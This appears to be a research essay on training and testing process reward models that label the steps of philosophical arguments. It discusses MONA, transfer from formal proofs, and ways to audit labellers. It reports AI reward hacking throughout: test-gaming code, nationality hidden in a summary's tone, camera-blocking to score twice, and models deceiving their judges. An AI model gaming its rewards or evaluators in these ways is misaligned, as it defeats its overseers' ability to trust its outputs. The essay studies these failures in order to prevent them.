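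Some evidence suggests that checking individual statements would catch a lot of deception. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which a person or a model tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Persuaders used misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so in nearly all the misleading conversations a checker would have had at least one false statement to find. But these persuaders had no step labels to evade, and training that penalized false statements would push a model toward true but misleading ones. Raters also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

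How a step is presented also affects how well people judge it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share was very high when people saw only an explanation supporting the answer, and lowest when they saw points for and against it. A labeler should probably see the best available objection beside each step.

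How developers use the labels may matter as much as how they collect them. Suppose a model writes essays of ten steps. The soundness of each step varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1. A fluent style adds the same amount to every label in an essay, and that amount varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer could pick the highest-labeled of 16 versions of each step, with the style varying between versions, or pick the essay with the highest total label out of 16. Either way, the model writes 160 steps.

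| What the developer selects | Gain in soundness per step | Gain from style per step |
|---|---|---|
| The best version of each step | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| The essay with the highest total | 0.30 | 0.75 |

When the developer adds up the labels, sound and unsound steps partly cancel out, but all ten steps get the bonus for style. Combining step labels into one score for training can therefore remove much of their advantage.

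### Approval without credit for later steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning also lets a step earn credit for what happens later. If r_i is the reward for step i, the model learns to choose the step that maximizes:

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

where γ determines how much later rewards count. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues studied, replaces this with the immediate reward plus the overseer's own estimate of how useful the step will be:

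r_i(immediate) + r_i(approval)

An experiment showed the difference clearly. A model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct, and the program was then graded on those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. When the rewards stayed the same but the tests got no credit for the program's later success, the model stopped doing this and wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests.

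A definition can serve the same purpose in an essay. If the author defines being "to blame" as being the ultimate source of everything that led to an act, a labeler can easily approve the later steps from determinism to the absence of blame. Ordinary training on step labels would reward the definition for making those steps easy to approve. Under MONA, the definition would be rewarded only if a labeler found it reasonable when it was introduced.

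MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what happens next, so Farquhar and colleagues exclude several automatic ways of labeling steps, including the rollouts in *Math-Shepherd*. They tested a rollout-based reward in a task where a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. When a fixed copy of the model completed the task and the result set the summary's reward, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. So although an overseer's judgment is usually a poor substitute for an answer key in mathematics, it has an advantage over rollouts here.

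The drawback is that the model may learn less. Heath examined a simple game in which a model can block a camera to score twice. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to none and produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. When Heath trained a model to supply the approval instead, the best version also never cheated, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. These training runs were very short, so longer ones might do better. In philosophy, the method would also discourage unusual ideas, because a distinction whose value becomes clear only ten steps later will earn little approval unless the labeler can foresee its use.

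Training on judged steps therefore brings back the problem, but the problem is more limited if the labels are more accurate than a verdict on the whole and each step is rewarded only for its own label. None of these experiments compared step approval with essay grades on philosophical arguments, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### What can still get past the labeler

Even under MONA, a labeler may rate a confident statement of the disputed principle about blame higher than a hesitant one, especially if the labeler already believes the principle. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but errors can be spread thinly across smaller steps.

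Suppose an argument needs 20 premises, each with a 95% chance of being true. Each premise looks acceptable, but if the chances are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. A reward based on the lowest step score would still be 0.95. Multiplying the scores would lower the reward to 0.36, but it would also give an author a higher reward for leaving half the premises unstated.

A change of meaning can be spread out too:

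1. The driver could not have stopped, whatever she had tried.
2. So stopping was not in her power.
3. Only what is open to a person is in her power.
4. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature leave only one course open to anyone.
5. So if determinism is true, no one has the power to do anything else.

The first line is about what the driver could do if she tried, and the fourth is about what is possible given the same past. Each line looks like a small restatement or a reasonable consequence of the others, so a labeler who reads them one at a time may accept all five. To catch the change, the labeler would need a separate label for whether "open" and "power" keep the same meaning throughout.

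Framing is harder to label because it may not appear in any step. The free-will argument opens with the driver whose brakes fail, whom few readers would blame. It could have opened with a driver who set out exhausted and fell asleep at the wheel. That driver could not have stopped at the moment of the crash either, but many readers would blame her, and the principle about blame would immediately need a qualification about earlier choices. The step about the brakes contains nothing false, so a labeler would notice the problem only if she also assessed the choice of example, which would require her to think of the sleeping driver on her own.

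## Training a labeler where answers exist, and testing it on philosophy

A developer could train the PRM on subjects with ground truth and then have it label philosophy, which would avoid training on approval. The PRM would learn from labels that don't depend on how a step sounds or whether anyone likes its conclusion. But it would have to apply what it learned to arguments that look quite different from its training data. Researchers have tested how well this kind of transfer works between other subjects.

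### From formal proofs to ordinary prose

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, a method that uses formal checkers to produce the labels. Small language models wrote formal solutions to logic problems and formal proofs about grade-school word problems. The solver Z3 checked the solutions and Isabelle checked the proofs, one step at a time, so a correct step after a mistake was still labeled correct. The researchers trained two models on the 40,000 labels, half of which marked errors, and tested them on reasoning in ordinary English.

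The test on ProcessBench measured how often a PRM scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Training on labeled formal steps raised the figure from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model, so the labels helped with informal mathematics.

The results were less even on tasks further from the training data, where each PRM picked one of seven solutions.

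| Correct answers when picking one of seven | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Exam questions without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Puzzles about schedules, swapped objects and word order | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

The task in the first row is probably the closest to labeling an inference in an essay. Llama improved on that task and on the puzzles, but none of Qwen's changes was statistically significant. The benefit may therefore depend on the model as much as on the labels.

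In one puzzle, someone saw Sarah working at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the task was to work out when she could have gone to an art show. The conclusion in one solution was that she could only have gone between 11am and 2pm. The original Llama model gave this step a score of 0.94, and the trained model gave it 0.06. Noticing that a conclusion contradicts its premises is useful in any subject.

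Formal training can also make a PRM too strict. After this training, the Llama model's score for a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44 fell from 1.00 to 0.68. Strictness would do more damage in philosophy, where authors leave many premises unstated. The free-will argument, for example, depends on an unstated principle about blame. A labeler that required every premise to be stated would reject most good essays.

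Kamoi and colleagues suggest that the skill transfers because the PRM's task, marking a step correct or incorrect, is the same whatever notation the step uses. *VeriBound* (2026) calls the result empirically compelling but points out that it lacked a theoretical explanation. Without one, it is hard to predict which other subjects the skill will transfer to.

A similar experiment had a weaker result. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM trained on artificial symbolic reasoning and tested on ProcessBench. Its F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, still far below the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels.

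### Philosophy as an exam subject

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to philosophy by using college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They took 16 model-written solutions to each question and chose the answer by vote, weighting each solution by the lowest score a PRM gave any of its steps. The table shows the change in accuracy from a plain majority vote, in percentage points.

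| | Mathematics | Law | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 62.4% | 35.9% | 44.8% |
| Five PRMs trained on mathematics | +1.7 to +4.8 | −0.2 to +1.3 | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| VersaPRM, trained on all 14 subjects | +6.5 | +7.9 | +4.3 |

On the test's 149 philosophy questions, the best mathematical PRM gained less than one correct answer and VersaPRM gained about six. Almost none of what the mathematical PRMs learned from human labels or rollouts helped with philosophy.

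VersaPRM's gain doesn't show that a PRM can label a subject it wasn't trained on, because its training data included other philosophy questions from the same collection. A model judge had labeled the steps after being given the correct answer. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its verdicts on solutions it had marked as correct. When they removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the judge's instructions, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. The sample contained only 30 such solutions, and because the researchers removed both at once, the effect of removing the answer alone is unclear. The judge was a 2024 model, and the newer judge in *SPARK* labeled mathematics well without answers.

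A broader mixture of subjects seemed to help. A PRM trained on a random sample of the data beat one trained on the same amount of mathematics alone, and was slightly better even at mathematics. A developer who wants to label philosophy should therefore probably include law, science and history in the training data, as well as logic.

All of these tests relied on known answers or on expert labels for mathematics. An exam question needs an agreed answer, so philosophy exam questions are more likely to be about what Kant thought than about whether he was right. A PRM could do well on such questions without being able to judge the disputed principle about blame.

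Training may also transfer better from open-ended requests to mathematics than the other way around. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write answers instead of labeling steps. Rewarding a small model for correct mathematical answers raised its win rate on open-ended requests from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training it instead on open-ended requests with a reward model raised the win rate to 61.2%, and it solved almost as many competition problems as the model trained on mathematics (79.2% against 79.8%). However, another model judged the open-ended answers, so part of the larger gain may come from preferences that the judge and the reward model share.

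### Whether good reasoning carries over

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, is hopeful about transfer and describes a plan he credits to Carl Shulman. Developers would build several AI systems that reason by different rules, for example giving more or less weight to intuitions about particular cases. They would see which systems did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those systems about philosophy. The same plan could work for step labelers, by training several with different instructions and keeping the one most accurate where answers exist.

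He is optimistic mainly because people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the observable universe. Evolution selected people for reproduction rather than for true philosophical beliefs, but it produced a general ability to reason that leads them to some true ones. An AI trained on answerable questions might acquire a similarly general ability. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that an AI able to get important moral questions right is possible in principle.

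The plan's weakness is that it can only choose between rules that give different results on answerable questions. Suppose two labelers are equally accurate in mathematics and physics, and both correctly report what causal and evidential decision theory recommend in every case. One accepts the dominance principle as a guide to Newcomb's problem and the other rejects it. Their scores would be the same, so the plan would give no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the related problem that reaching the right view in ethics may require the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning.

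A reader replying in Forethought's newsletter doubted that success on verifiable questions is a sufficient guide to philosophical ones. The reader argued that if the two kinds differ in relevant ways, we should try to correct for the differences by careful reasoning. Another comment proposed adding philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. The reader thought this would be an improvement but also wanted to ask whether the AI's basic norms of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That would again require human judgment, but of a few general norms instead of hundreds of thousands of steps.

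Training on answerable questions may also do harm. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* conjectures that it teaches models to sound certain, because "I don't know" usually gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor. This evidence is about facts, not philosophy, but a PRM trained only on "correct" and "incorrect" would similarly have no label for an unsettled step. "Thinking" modes barely helped models judge critiques, which also suggests that skill at checkable problems carries over poorly.

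Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Much of philosophy extends familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and he suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to do this. For example, our existing moral practices may not determine whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People may still care about extending those practices in their own way, even if another way would be no less rational. Teaching an AI to do philosophy might then be more like raising it in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, though Carlsmith expects skills from logic, mathematics, law and forecasting to help.

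If he is right, the steps of the free-will argument need different standards. There is a neutral answer to whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and training on logic could help a labeler find it. But whether blame applies to people whose acts were determined may depend on whose concept of blame is used. The standard for that step would be what the people who hold the concept would accept after reflection. Quick approval doesn't measure this standard, and a model could still exploit it.

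### Using plausibility only as a test

A forum commenter recommends a different role for human judgment, which is to train the AI in some other way, have an independent reason to think it competent, and use plausibility only to detect errors. The comment is on *The Cognitive Theoretic Model of the Universe*, a review of Chris Langan's metaphysical theory. The commenter is probably Wei Dai, because the comment mentions earlier writing on how philosophical reasoning works, and Dai has cited such an essay elsewhere. The commenter observes that people who start out confused can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take, so training an AI to be plausible gives little assurance that it will reach the truth.

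The comment was a reply to another participant, who had argued that the alternatives also mostly reward plausibility. Training on questions where people are confident rewards what they find plausible, and consistency checks do the same in a narrower sense. This is largely true, but choosing steps for an expert's approval still differs from asking for her opinion afterward. In the earlier example, a developer who kept the most approved of 16 steps also selected for anything besides correctness that wins approval. If he chose the step by some other signal and then asked an expert, her approval would be better evidence that the step was correct, because he hadn't chosen it to please her.

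Developers can apply this rule to step labels from any source, including a PRM trained on logic, a model judge or a panel of philosophers. They can test the labels in several ways without an answer to the disputed question.

### Planting errors in known places

A developer can test the labeler in one way by inserting an error into one step of an argument and checking whether the labeler finds it. She knows where the error is because she put it there. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses the same idea in a game where a program secretly makes one player a spy and rewards the others for identifying the spy. The program assigned the role, so it can check their guesses exactly.

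The developer can write a version of the free-will argument that uses "could" in one sense throughout, then change a later line so that it needs the other sense. She should record both whether the labeler rejects the argument and whether it finds the changed line. Locating an error is harder than single-step accuracy suggests. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* reports that, in tests on artificial reasoning, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but identified the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of arguments.

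The errors must also be recognizable to both sides of the dispute, such as an invalid inference or a misstatement of a theory. Negating the principle about blame would not plant a known error, because nobody knows whether the principle is true.

Kamoi and colleagues warn that inserted mistakes tend to be artificial. If a model rewrites one step to make it wrong, a labeler may detect only the change in style. The developer can test for this by having the same model reword other steps without changing their meaning. If the labeler rejects the reworded steps about as often as the wrong ones, it is detecting the rewriting and not the error.

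The main limitation is that someone must think of each kind of error before planting it. Zeng and colleagues had a model insert 73,829 errors of five kinds: contradictions of earlier steps, irrelevant information, false facts, false assumptions about the question and misreadings of it. Training on them did not significantly improve the PRM. None of these kinds covers a shift in a word's meaning or a slanted choice of example, so a labeler could find every planted error and still approve the free-will argument. A developer could add these two because philosophers already know to look for them, but couldn't add a kind of error that nobody has noticed.

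Suppose a labeler finds 95% of errors of the kinds planted in the test and 20% of all others. If the planted kinds make up 60% of the errors in real essays, the labeler will find 65% of the errors in those essays (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20%), but it will score 95% on the test. We can't estimate the 60% share from the test, because that share depends on errors the test doesn't include.

False alarms are hard to count for a similar reason. The developer knows which steps she changed, but she doesn't know whether all the others are correct. If the labeler rejects a step she left alone, it may have found a real mistake in the original argument.

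### The same inference for opposite conclusions

Another test is to put the same form of inference into arguments for opposite conclusions. Here are two about Newcomb's problem:

- If the best choice is the one whose takers usually leave richest, you should take one box. The best choice is the one whose takers usually leave richest. So you should take one box.
- If the best choice is the one that pays more whatever Box 2 holds, you should take both boxes. The best choice is the one that pays more whatever Box 2 holds. So you should take both boxes.

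Both arguments are valid, so the final step should get the same label in each, even from someone who rejects one of the premises. A developer can also write invalid pairs, for example by denying the "if" clause and concluding that the "then" clause is false. A formal checker can confirm which forms are valid.

Suppose a developer writes 100 such pairs, 50 valid and 50 invalid, and asks a labeler whether each conclusion follows. She first runs a reordering test, showing it each pair in both orders. It labels 196 of the 200 inferences (98%) the same way both times, so it passes easily. She then counts the inferences it approved when it saw the one-box argument first.

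| | Arguments for one box | Arguments for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inferences approved | 48 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Invalid inferences approved | 21 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| All inferences approved | 69 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Correct labels | 77 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The labeler fails the opposite-conclusion test because it approves 27 more inferences when the conclusion is to take one box. An unbiased labeler would approve about as many on each side. The reordering test missed the bias because swapping the arguments doesn't change their conclusions. A labeler that judged inferences only by their conclusions would get a perfect score for consistency on that test without checking whether any inference was valid.

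The bias doesn't show in overall accuracy either, because the labeler is right about equally often on both sides but errs in opposite directions. In 21 of its 23 mistakes on arguments for one box, it approves an invalid inference. In 14 of its 20 mistakes on arguments for both boxes, it rejects a valid one. A model trained on these labels would earn approval 69% of the time by arguing for one box and 42% of the time by arguing for both, with no difference in the quality of its logic.

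A labeler can pass the opposite-conclusion test without labeling accurately. One that approves every step treats both sides alike, and so does one that labels steps at random, though the planted errors would expose both. The test also works only for steps that should get the same label, such as two inferences of the same form, or the sentence about the filled boxes when it appears in essays on opposite sides. It can't be used to compare two different premises, because one may be true and the other false.

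### Rewording and opposing experts

The developer should also reword steps without changing their content, making some plainer and others more confident. If the labels change, the labeler is responding to style, but consistent labels may still repeat the same mistake for every version.

Rewording is riskier in philosophy than in mathematics because a small change in wording can alter the claim. A reader may take "She could not have stopped" and "Stopping was not in her power" in different senses, even though they look interchangeable. Someone who did not write the new version should therefore confirm that it means the same as the original, and philosophers on both sides of the debate should agree that it does.

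Validity doesn't show whether a premise is true, so to test premises the developer can recruit experts with opposing views. For the free-will argument, she would want some who think people can be to blame even if determinism is true and some who deny it. The experts should label each step independently before discussing it. The most informative labels go against the expert's own view, as when someone who accepts the conclusion finds a fault in the argument for it.

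The labeler should usually match the two groups' judgment when they agree. Their agreement isn't ground truth, though, because even opponents may overlook the same objection. If the groups divide along the lines of their views, the best label is probably "disputed", and a labeler that regularly matches one group's judgments in these cases has learned that group's position.

### Testing again after training

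Before training a model on the labels, the developer should set aside some of the experts and a frozen judge, which doesn't change during training. Their ratings should not affect the rewards or any choice of settings. If the training reward rises while these ratings stay the same, the model is probably learning to exploit the labeler.

If all the ratings rise, the arguments may have improved, or the model may only have found something that appeals to every rater. One model trained by Liu and colleagues deceived both the judge that rewarded it and the stronger model that evaluated it. Using a frozen judge from a different developer and showing the experts the best available objection to each step would both make this less likely.

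Tests lose their value if the developer keeps changing the labeler until it passes. Suppose a worthless labeler has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If she tries 20 such labelers and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). She should save some arguments and experts for a final test that she runs only once.

She should then repeat every test on arguments written by the trained model. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, rewording revealed how much style affected the scores only after training. Tests with planted errors may have a similar weakness. A labeler that catches 90% of the shifts in meaning in ordinary essays may catch a much smaller share in the trained model's essays, because training has rewarded the kinds of shift that the labeler misses.
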